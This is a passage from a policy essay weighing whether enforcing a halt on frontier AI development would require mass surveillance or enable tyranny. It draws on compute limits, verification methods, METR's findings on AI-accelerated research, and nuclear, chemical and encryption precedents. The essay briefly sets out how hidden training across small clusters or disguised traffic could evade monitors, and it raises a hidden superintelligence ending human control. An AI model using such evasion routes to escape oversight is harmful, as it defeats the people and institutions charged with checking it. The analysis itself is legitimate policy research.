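These are good reasons to expect more time than the table shows, but none stops the decline. If a halt lasted for decades and methods kept improving even 1.6-fold a year, ordinary computers would eventually matter. The third premise therefore holds for a long halt during which research continues.

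### Restricting research or watching computers

A government that wants a long halt can either slow the improvement in methods by restricting research, or let research continue and monitor smaller and smaller computers.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research because they find the alternative, monitoring consumer computers, unacceptable. They admit that without such restrictions, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Supporters of a halt rarely concede this much to their critics, and the concession means that the whole plan depends on stopping research.

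Restrictions on research could target fewer people than restrictions on computing hardware. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, whereas billions own a computer or a phone. But ideas are harder to monitor than chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Carlsmith thinks a government that seriously enforced a research ban at home could deter most people, as governments already do with some research on biological and chemical weapons. Checking on a rival country is much harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

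Carlsmith argues that governments would need surveillance "much scarier" than chip controls require if they wanted to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI algorithms. Officials would have to know what talented people were thinking about and whom they told. Carlsmith considers this a possibly fatal problem for a halt of several decades.

A ban on new algorithms might also miss much of the progress. Epoch AI argues that most of it may come from better training data, for instance by filtering out bad text or having one model write examples for another. Thousands of firms clean data for harmless reasons. Inspectors could check the data in approved training runs, but they would struggle to tell which data work elsewhere was dangerous.

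The amount of surveillance either approach needs depends partly on how many violations the world can survive. Ordinary laws work even though some people break them. But if one hidden superintelligence could end human control, catching 99% of offenders might not be enough. As long as offenders need a data centre, a few intelligence agencies can come close to catching all of them. If offenders needed only a laptop, catching them all would take something like Bostrom's freedom tag.

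### What inspectors would learn about people

Verification methods vary greatly in how much privacy they take away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys most of the methods in the table, and Peter Barnett discusses the last two.

| Method | Who comes under scrutiny | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Owners and staff of data centres | Where the chips are and who goes near them |
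| Location signals from the chips | Owners of AI chips | Roughly where each chip is |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Owners of data centres | Almost nothing about the work |
| Rerunning some of the declared work | AI companies and perhaps their customers | Code and data, unless a secure site does the rerunning |
| Interviews | AI researchers | What they work on |
| Checking what people use a model for | Everyone who uses the model | Their requests, including private ones |
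| Searching internet traffic for hidden training | Potentially anyone online | Who exchanges unusual amounts of data |

The first four methods mostly expose business secrets. A chatbot user loses little privacy if a technician fits slower cables, because nobody has to read what the chips are processing. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its activity without revealing the details. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

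Most of the less intrusive technology wasn't ready when they wrote, but they argue that inspectors can often make up for this with more physical access, such as entering a data centre. A halt that began soon would therefore be more intrusive for companies than one that began after years of engineering work, but the timing would make little difference to most other people.

The last two rows come much closer to mass surveillance. Officials might search internet traffic if people learned to train a dangerous model across many small clusters, each legal on its own. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this kind of training. Peter Barnett suggests first limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, which would be far less intrusive than searching traffic. If that failed, governments could lower the permitted size of clusters, ask internet providers to look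 for suspicious transfers, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He notes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic anyway.

If someone had already trained a dangerous model, enforcement would have to include checking what people use models for. The treaty leaves out such checks on the assumption that today's models are safe enough to run without them.

### Acting early

Yudkowsky and Soares think the prospect of more invasive enforcement is a reason to hurry. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a ban today "would not need to be particularly invasive", because a cutting-edge model needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. They say meaningful AI development on a laptop might be possible in ten years, but only if humanity lets chips and algorithms keep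 improving. They think a ban need not intrude on the average person's life any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a ban would mean searching homes next year. It is less convincing about the longer term. The ban stays narrow only if it stops research on algorithms, which Carlsmith finds the most frightening part to enforce. It is also harder to enforce than nuclear controls, because ideas that someone can have at home make AI threefold easier to develop each year, while uranium doesn't become easier to enrich at that rate.

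Peter Barnett makes a more cautious case for acting early. He wants governments to act now to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and develop monitoring technology, so that they could impose a halt later. These measures would cost relatively little, but they would give officials some new powers before anyone had shown that a halt was necessary. Those powers would mainly apply to companies that make or own large numbers of chips.

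### Removing the chips

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to found Britain's AI Safety Institute, would target AI hardware. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger told Henri Mattila that governments could take three courses. They could "let it rip" and hope for the best. They could "lock it down" by watching everything that everyone does on any computer, which Krueger considers dangerous and likely to fail. Or they could get rid of the giant AI data centres, the recent AI chips and the advanced factories that make those chips, and leave consumer devices alone.

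Krueger's plan has an advantage over the treaty. A government that broke the treaty would have chips ready to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries had instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Other governments could see the construction long before it became dangerous, and would have less reason to search for secret projects. Researchers would also have far fewer chips for experiments, which would slow improvements in algorithms without anyone having to monitor researchers' email.

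Krueger's plan protects privacy by removing large data centres, but this would take away more commercial freedom and more useful tools than the treaty would. Companies couldn't serve most of the chatbot users and hospitals that could keep using today's models under the treaty. Mattila, who is sceptical of both AI doom and political overreach, objects that such proposals give governments extraordinary power over information and private enterprise, and says their supporters must first show how a catastrophe would happen.

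Removing the data centres wouldn't remove every risk either. People would still have graphics cards at home, along with any open models small enough to run on them. A ban on future consumer chips above a certain speed would help, and officials could enforce it at the factory. But if somebody found a way to build dangerous AI on the computers people already own, governments would face the same unpleasant choice as before.

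### A halt of a few years

Carlsmith answers the surveillance objection by proposing a more modest goal. He thinks a large coalition that monitored chips could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, even if it couldn't stop secret work on algorithms. The coalition could plan to tighten its limits as methods improved. The first extra years would also be the most valuable, because alignment researchers could use them to deal with the easier problems.

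If progress is threefold a year, a three-year halt would bring the limit down to a little over half an H100. Inspectors would have to track individual AI chips, which still cost far more than most people spend on a computer, but they could leave ordinary graphics cards alone. If progress is tenfold a year, the limit would reach those cards more than a year before the halt ended, unless the limits had started with a margin. The mass-surveillance objection therefore doesn't apply to a short halt if progress is slow or a dangerous model needs far more compute than the treaty assumes.

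If solving alignment took thirty years, governments would have to either extend the halt into the period when enforcement became intrusive or let it end while the danger remained. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to commit to either in advance. He wants governments to keep weighing the benefits of further delay against the drawbacks of the power needed to enforce it.

### When AI does the research

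Each of these replies assumes that AI research still needs scarce experts and large numbers of chips. That assumption became weaker in 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look inside a company so far. METR had access to unpublished data, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

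The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

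If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress as well, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold. The treaty's limit would then shrink to one H100 in about 15 months instead of two and a half years. This is only an illustration, because METR measured how capable Anthropic's models were, not how much compute others would need to copy them. The acceleration also happened at a company with very large computing resources, which a halt would cut off.

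Coordination problems may also slow AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. Similarly, adding staff to an office rarely speeds up a project in proportion to the number added.

The more serious problem for a narrow halt is that AI might become able to do the forbidden research. The treaty relies on interviewing and tracking a small population of experts, and Peter Barnett warns that these restrictions would become far less effective if AI could do the experts' work. Somebody with a capable model and a few chips could do the research without hiring experts, who could be tracked or could report their employer to the authorities. Governments would then have to monitor what people did with existing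 models, which the treaty was designed to avoid.

Companies could do some of this for models on their own servers, where they already look for misuse. They could refuse requests for help with forbidden research and report persistent offenders. Users would lose some privacy, but officials wouldn't need access to anyone's home computer. Open-weight models are harder to police because users can run them privately. They also trail the best closed models by only a few months, so a research ability now confined to a few companies may soon spread.

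Governments can't count on a clear warning either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

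A narrow halt is therefore probably still possible, but for less time than before. Twice the earlier pace is still far short of a model that can invent better training methods alone on a few chips, and large training runs still need large data centres. A government that acted while both were true could exempt home computers for some years. If it waited until anyone could download a model that did good AI research by itself, it would have to either inspect what people ran on their own machines or accept that the research would continue.

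## Whether the enforcing power would be abused or become permanent

Even a halt that left home computers alone would give officials considerable power. They would know who owned each large cluster of AI chips, they would decide who could train what, and they could put a company out of business for disobeying. The fourth premise of the authoritarian objection is that people with this much power will abuse it. The fifth is that the result could be lasting tyranny, meaning unaccountable rule that its subjects can no longer end.

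Critics of a halt can make their case without claiming that it will lead to lasting tyranny. A 5% chance of that outcome would be a serious objection, for the same reason that a 5% chance of extinction is a serious objection to building superintelligence.

### What the critics expect

In 2023, Nora Belrose doubted that governments could ever agree on a worldwide pause, and she thought enforcing one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She gave little argument for this and mostly referred readers to other people's essays. Her detailed predictions were about less ambitious pauses. She expected that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and that countries inside the pause would be tempted to attack those outside it.

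Robin Hanson, an economist who sees AIs as humanity's descendants, argued in September 2026 that a modest rule could grow. Like Matthew Barnett, he expects falling costs to force a regulator to watch ever more firms and countries. He also argues that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion stay the same. He sees little sign that researchers are close to controlling AI reliably, so regulators could go on expressing concern for a very long time. For that reason, he finds the word "pause" misleading.

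Agencies don't always grow. Congress deregulated American air fares in 1978 and later closed the board that had set them for forty years. But an AI regulator could point to a much more frightening danger, and Hanson's argument about falling costs doesn't assume that anyone wants power. He accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so he and the supporters of a halt disagree largely about how bad the problem is.

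Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, worries about companies as well as officials in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that people can misuse any general-purpose tool, including a computer or a pen, so the only way to guarantee that the public won't misuse a powerful model is to deny them access to it. Customers would then get a restricted chat service, while a few companies' staff used the full version. If AI became extremely powerful, so would those companies. Ambitious people would try to steal the models, or get jobs in the companies and government departments that controlled access. A licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the technology.

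This is a better argument against licensing than against a ban, because a licence gives some people what others may not have. Under a ban on training more powerful models, nobody would have privileged access to one, although companies would keep the advantage of any models they had already trained but not released. Howard would rather regulate what people use AI for, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. That proposal looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer.

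Controlling AI chips could also threaten privacy. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an adviser to the US government on chip export controls, rejects the popular comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure that it is used only for power without monitoring electricity users. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to block only excessively risky uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

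The contrast is sound, but it matters more for a rule about how AI is used than for a limit on the size of training runs, which slower cables can help enforce.

The essay's argument about timing is harder to answer. Whoever controls the world's computing power will be very powerful, and politicians are more likely to use that power to entrench themselves during a period of rapid democratic decline. The writer thinks this control probably creates more danger than it removes, and adds that the resulting society could be worse than extinction if it contained enough suffering. The writer still supports some export controls and checks on chip customers. Stricter measures could end up under the control of the politician their supporters trust least, since that politician may win the next election.

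Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, expresses a similar fear in religious terms. In 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, whose rise marks the beginning of the end times in the Bible. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them surprisingly libertarian, since they warn of government overreach and a one-world state. The Week's *Religion* reports that Thiel called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who could bring about global totalitarian rule. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as a type of person who seeks to dominate the world, as Nero and perhaps Napoleon did.

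Thiel restated the argument in the journal First Things in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the tyrant in that essay is obsessed with peace, talks about safety and global coordination, and appeals to dangers such as AI and nuclear war. Fortune objects that this portrait fits everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel. It also can't help anyone tell a tyrant from an honest official facing a real danger, because it would fit both. Leaving the theology aside, though, Thiel has a reasonable point that frightened people accept powers they would normally refuse, and that a danger nobody can measure makes a convenient pretext.

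### Four routes to abuse

A government could enforce the rules selectively. Suppose four companies have models that can automate AI research, which the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid. A president could have prosecutors charge the one whose owner funds the opposition and ignore the rest. The prosecutors might not need to win, because the threat of 20 years in prison would make most executives cooperate.

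Officials could also use the monitoring for other purposes. A register of who rents large amounts of computing power would interest tax inspectors and foreign spies. Records of interviews with AI researchers would show who has friends abroad. If enforcement ever extended to what people ask chatbots, officials would learn about illnesses, affairs and political opinions.

The state could exempt its own AI projects. Mattila notes that most governments seem more concerned with keeping their lead in AI than with restraining it, so the enforcer would have a strong motive to continue development in secret or to write itself an exception. Whether a law covers the state depends on its wording. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, though "entity" may well include it. The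 British draft defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the state, so ministers might argue that a system under police control isn't covered. The nationalisation option that Legisletter lists in Senator Hawley's testing bill could leave the government owning the systems it was supposed to restrain.

An exemption for the enforcing power would be worse than the other abuses because it would create the unequal access that Howard feared. Whoever controlled the police and army would also have the only powerful AI.

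A temporary measure might never end. Several current proposals, including the U.S. Senate bill against new data centres, end when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date, and politicians can delay meeting it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted an agency to oversee AI, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes that act because its ban is permanent and binds only one country.

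People who worry about a halt becoming permanent often fear something other than tyranny. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, which would be hard to restart once a pause had frightened investors. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace finds this worry bizarre, and compares it to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. Earlier slumps in AI funding support each view a little, since investors came back but took years to do so.

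A permanent ban on AI development would not by itself be tyranny. Dozens of countries ban human cloning with no end date and still change their governments at elections. The danger is that the emergency powers, including secret inspections and orders against people who have broken no law, could last even after the ban had become pointless.

### Regulation at home and between rivals

Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a regulator can stop a project without owning any AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them or forcing manufacturers to merge. An AI company could likewise send its safety case to a government office, keep its methods secret from competitors and go on competing. Governments already have the power to block new technologies, so Carlsmith doesn't think a domestic AI regulator would concentrate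 power much further.

This is mostly persuasive. It doesn't prevent favouritism, and aviation is also an example of the regulatory capture that Howard expects. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other. But that kind of capture makes rules too lenient, which endangers passengers without helping the regulator to rule them.

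Rival countries have no neutral office to review their safety cases, because each would expect international examiners to leak its methods to its rivals. The countries could share everything, which would nearly merge their programmes into one central project. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others while judging its own models.

Carlsmith mentions a strategy of the second kind that Dario Amodei described in 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips. It would use the resulting military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperated. Such a coalition could enforce a slowdown, though Amodei wasn't writing mainly about safety. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans like this, even with democracies in charge, because the enforcer would have the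 most powerful AI.

Rivals might also attack before the enforcer became too strong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. That would be difficult because the next president would not have to show the same restraint.

A stricter rule avoids part of the problem. If nobody may take the next step in AI development, no country has to show its methods to an examiner, and no central project is needed. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted comes close to such a rule for the largest models, but its members would eventually have to solve the problem if they wanted to end the halt safely. A treaty also has to be strong enough to resist enormous commercial and military incentives, and Carlsmith expects that strength to bring unprecedented risks of abuse.

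Restraint could also lead to tyranny even if the enforcers never abused their power. If democracies slowed down and authoritarian countries didn't, or used the time to catch up, a dictatorship might be the first to gain permanent military dominance. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. The risk is a strong objection to a long halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that binds every country in practice.

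### What would make tyranny last

Most dictatorships end, whether because the dictator dies, the soldiers refuse to shoot, the economy fails or a foreign army invades. To last, a tyranny would have to prevent or survive all of these.

Advanced AI could remove several checks on rulers, because they would no longer need obedient soldiers or working taxpayers. A world state could remove another, because it would have no foreign rivals. The most dangerous arrangement would therefore be a worldwide authority that banned advanced AI for everyone else and kept it for itself.

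A halt that also bound the enforcers would deny them more advanced AI, the best tool for making their rule permanent. They would still depend on inspectors, soldiers and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating. This seriously weakens the fifth premise but doesn't defeat it, because the draft treaty would leave today's models running, and they can already read far more private messages than any secret police could hire people to read.

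The draft treaty also falls well short of a world government. It would create no world army or tax, and its two leading members, the United States and China, distrust each other. The Council would dominate people in other countries on the matters it regulates, but they could still elect their own parliaments. To extend that power into a tyranny over all other matters, the two countries would have to cooperate against the rest of the world, or one would have to defeat the other.

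The risk of abuse also grows with the length of the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the enforcing body has a 1% chance of falling into the hands of people who can make their power permanent. The total risk is then about 3% over three years and 26% over thirty. Critics who argue that a halt must last for decades are therefore describing the version in which this risk is highest.

### What the safeguards would block

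Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, adding sunset clauses and requiring transparency. Others have proposed further protections. None of these protections blocks all four routes.

| Safeguard | Selective enforcement | Reuse of monitoring | The state's own AI | Measures that never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law | Mostly blocked | Partly blocked | Open | Open |
| Sunset clause | Open | Open | Open | Mostly blocked |
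| Courts | Partly blocked | Blocked only if people find out | Mostly open | Partly blocked |
| Several independent bodies | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Open |
| Ban that binds governments | Open | Open | Blocked if others can check | Open |
| Privacy-preserving chip checks | Open | Mostly blocked | Open | Open |
| Citizens' assembly | Partly blocked | Open | Open without access | Partly blocked |

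A narrow law works best when it sets a numerical compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company can prove that it obeyed and show that a rival didn't. The law could also forbid officials to share what they learn with the police or tax office. But the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If regulators can lower it themselves, the law's scope grows as Hanson predicts, but if each change requires a new law, the legislature may be too slow.

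A sunset clause makes a power expire unless it is renewed. Without one, a US president who wants to keep a power can veto its repeal, and 34 of the 100 senators are enough to uphold the veto. A sunset clause lets either chamber of Congress end the power by refusing to renew it, but only if renewal requires a vote of the legislature. US presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

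A sunset clause is riskier in a treaty. The current draft lets either the United States or China prolong the halt. If the treaty expired unless both renewed it, either could end the halt by declining to renew, and companies might stockpile chips before the expiry date. Officials would also still know what they had learned about people while the treaty was in force.

Courts can protect a company that knows how officials have treated it, but they are much less useful against secret monitoring. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Judges also tend to defer to governments on military secrets, and an exempt AI project would probably be one. And if a Chinese inspector refused to allow a Portuguese academic's experiment, the academic would struggle to find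 a court with power over the inspector.

Dividing enforcement among separate agencies makes it harder for one person to use all of its powers. One agency could hold the chip register, a second could approve training runs and a third could prosecute. This helps little if a president can dismiss the heads of all three. American and Chinese officials would monitor each other, but with no outside body monitoring them, the two governments might quietly tolerate each other's military projects while enforcing the rules on everyone else.

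A ban that binds governments does the most to prevent lasting tyranny, because it would keep the enforcers from having the strongest AI. It is also the hardest to verify, because inspectors can visit commercial data centres but armies are reluctant to let them into military sites. Detection would depend largely on whistleblowers and foreign spies, and a small project might escape both. A law that clearly includes the armed forces would at least make a secret project illegal, giving an engineer who exposed it a much better defence.

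Privacy-preserving chip checks could show an inspector whether a cluster had broken the rules without revealing what it was computing. *Draconian measures* doubts that anyone can build a check that picks out only dangerous uses, but a check that measured only the size of a training run would be easier to build. The greater danger comes from chips that won't run without official permission. Whoever controlled that permission could switch off a newspaper's computers as easily as an illegal training run. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who studied such mechanisms, as saying that policing citizens' personal computers in this way would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A check that can only report violations is therefore much safer for freedom, though slower to stop them.

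A citizens' assembly could make enforcement easier to trust because it would be separate from governments and companies. Its members are usually ordinary people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. The political scientist Hélène Landemore proposed one with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) treats the AI race as a stag hunt, as Carlsmith does, meaning that each rival does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. On this view, rivals need assurance more than coercion, so a single world power is unnecessary. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can supply some of the verification, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to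 trust the evaluators' word. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of governments and laboratories might be a more credible witness.

The proposal addresses Belrose's and Thiel's concerns more directly than the other safeguards do, because it is meant to avoid creating a world authority. An assembly could also limit emergency powers in advance, and report when officials had treated similar companies differently or kept a measure in place for too long. Its members would be drawn by lottery, so they would have no career in the institution to protect.

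A global assembly would have two large weaknesses. Its members would depend on whoever chose their experts, and those from authoritarian countries might not dare to contradict their governments. The assembly also couldn't enforce anything. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a constitutional change in 2018 because the government held a referendum and the voters agreed, but there is no world electorate to back a global assembly. If the US or Chinese government refused to let it into a military data centre, the assembly could only announce the refusal, and the other government would have to decide whether to keep to the halt.

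## What earlier controls on technology did to freedom

Governments restricted dangerous knowledge and equipment long before AI. The available evidence is mixed, both on whether such controls work and on how much freedom people lose to them.

### Nuclear secrets and inspections

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress revised the law in 1954, and they couldn't own the enriched uranium to fuel them until 1964. Anyone who revealed bomb secrets in order to harm the country could be executed.

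The Act came too late to stop Soviet spies from obtaining an American bomb design, but it did help officials hide information from Americans. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any papers about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the patients' families learned what had happened only in the 1990s.

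In the *Progressive* case of 1979, the government used the Atomic Energy Act against someone who had never had access to secrets. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material and interviews. A federal judge stopped the magazine from printing his article, reasoning that a right to publish is worthless to people killed in a nuclear war. That is close to the argument that protecting freedom justifies restricting superintelligence. But the judge had to guess how much the article added to the risk, partly from secret affidavits that the magazine's editors never saw. A report with similar details turned out to be on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. After six months, a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

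Controls on materials have worked better than controls on ideas. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors measure a country's uranium and plutonium, compare the results with its records, and install seals and cameras. Governments and power companies have to put up with these inspections, but hardly anyone else notices them.

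In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built bombs. North Korea signed, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a stronger form of inspection, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium.

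Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to four new countries in half a century is a good result for a treaty. But even one failure of a treaty on superintelligence would be disastrous if a single uncontrolled system anywhere could end human control.

Better enrichment methods also weakened nuclear controls, and algorithmic progress might weaken limits on AI chips in the same way. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity that older diffusion plants needed, and they fit in an ordinary industrial building. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuge technology took decades to spread this way, but AI methods can spread within hours.

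### Chemical weapons and private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists and sets different rules for each. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare it, and inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes.

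Inspectors make around 240 visits to industrial sites in a normal year. At a phosgene plant they give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. The company may cover equipment that would reveal its trade secrets. A chemistry teacher or a small laboratory will probably never meet an inspector. Supporters of an AI treaty promise computer owners fairly similar rules, with thresholds, declarations and visits to large sites.

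By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, but some members had broken the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and a woman who later came across the discarded bottle died. Governments committed both violations, and routine factory inspections were unlikely to catch either one.

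Any member of the treaty can request a surprise inspection in such cases, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing a powerful country has diplomatic consequences, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The draft AI treaty provides for similar inspections, but they are of little use if no country dares to request one. Congress also weakened the chemical treaty within the United States by letting the president refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security and by barring inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories.

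American prosecutors stretched the law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread irritant chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn to the thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, seven years after her arrest.

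A more serious abuse took place in Iraq in the 1990s, when American intelligence officers used the separate inspections that the UN had imposed after the Gulf War as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. Any government that refuses to let AI inspectors into a military data centre can cite this as a reason.

### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon. Anyone could use strong encryption inside the country, but exporting it required a licence, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreigners' messages. This is the closest precedent for controlling software that anyone can copy.

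Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that was less than four printed pages long, and asked the State Department for permission to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the academic paper describing it, though they later dropped the requirement for the paper. Under a later version of the rules, people could print such code in a book but needed a licence to export it on a floppy disk or post it where foreigners could download it.

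Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1999, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The third judge objected that most people want encryption code for what it does and never read it. The same dispute has now returned with AI models.

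The judges also found evidence that some cryptographers were censoring themselves in case their remarks affected future licence applications. Philip Pettit, the philosopher of non-domination, worries about this kind of harm when an official can refuse permission for any reason. Software companies told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had a strong incentive not to criticise the system in public because the regulators could ruin them. An AI licensing office with similar discretion would probably have the same effect on AI companies.

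The rules also failed to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for violating the Arms Export Control Act but dropped the matter in early 1996. Zimmermann, quoted in *Looking Back at the Start of the Crypto Wars*, says the investigation only made PGP more popular. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 22% more than in December 1997, and judged their quality comparable to that of American products. The German company Brokat had won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than American browsers could.

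A group campaigning against the controls paid for part of that survey, so it wasn't disinterested. A 1996 government study that Hoffman and colleagues summarise found that American software still dominated the world market, and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving its security. Weaker security may have suited the intelligence agencies, but it left customers less safe. Some of the deliberately weak encryption that companies had built for export stayed in use for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit it on 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

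The FBI wanted to go further. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, an account by a privacy group that obtained internal documents, the bureau believed the government would also have to require that police could unlock encryption used within the United States. Congress never imposed this requirement. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by campaigners, found strong limits on domestic use in only a few countries, most of which had little respect for human rights. American officials were tempted to extend a control aimed at foreigners to their own citizens, but they failed.

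The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers nearly everywhere, though many products still needed a technical review first. Programmers could publish free source code without a review if they told the government where to find it. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) loosened the controls further.

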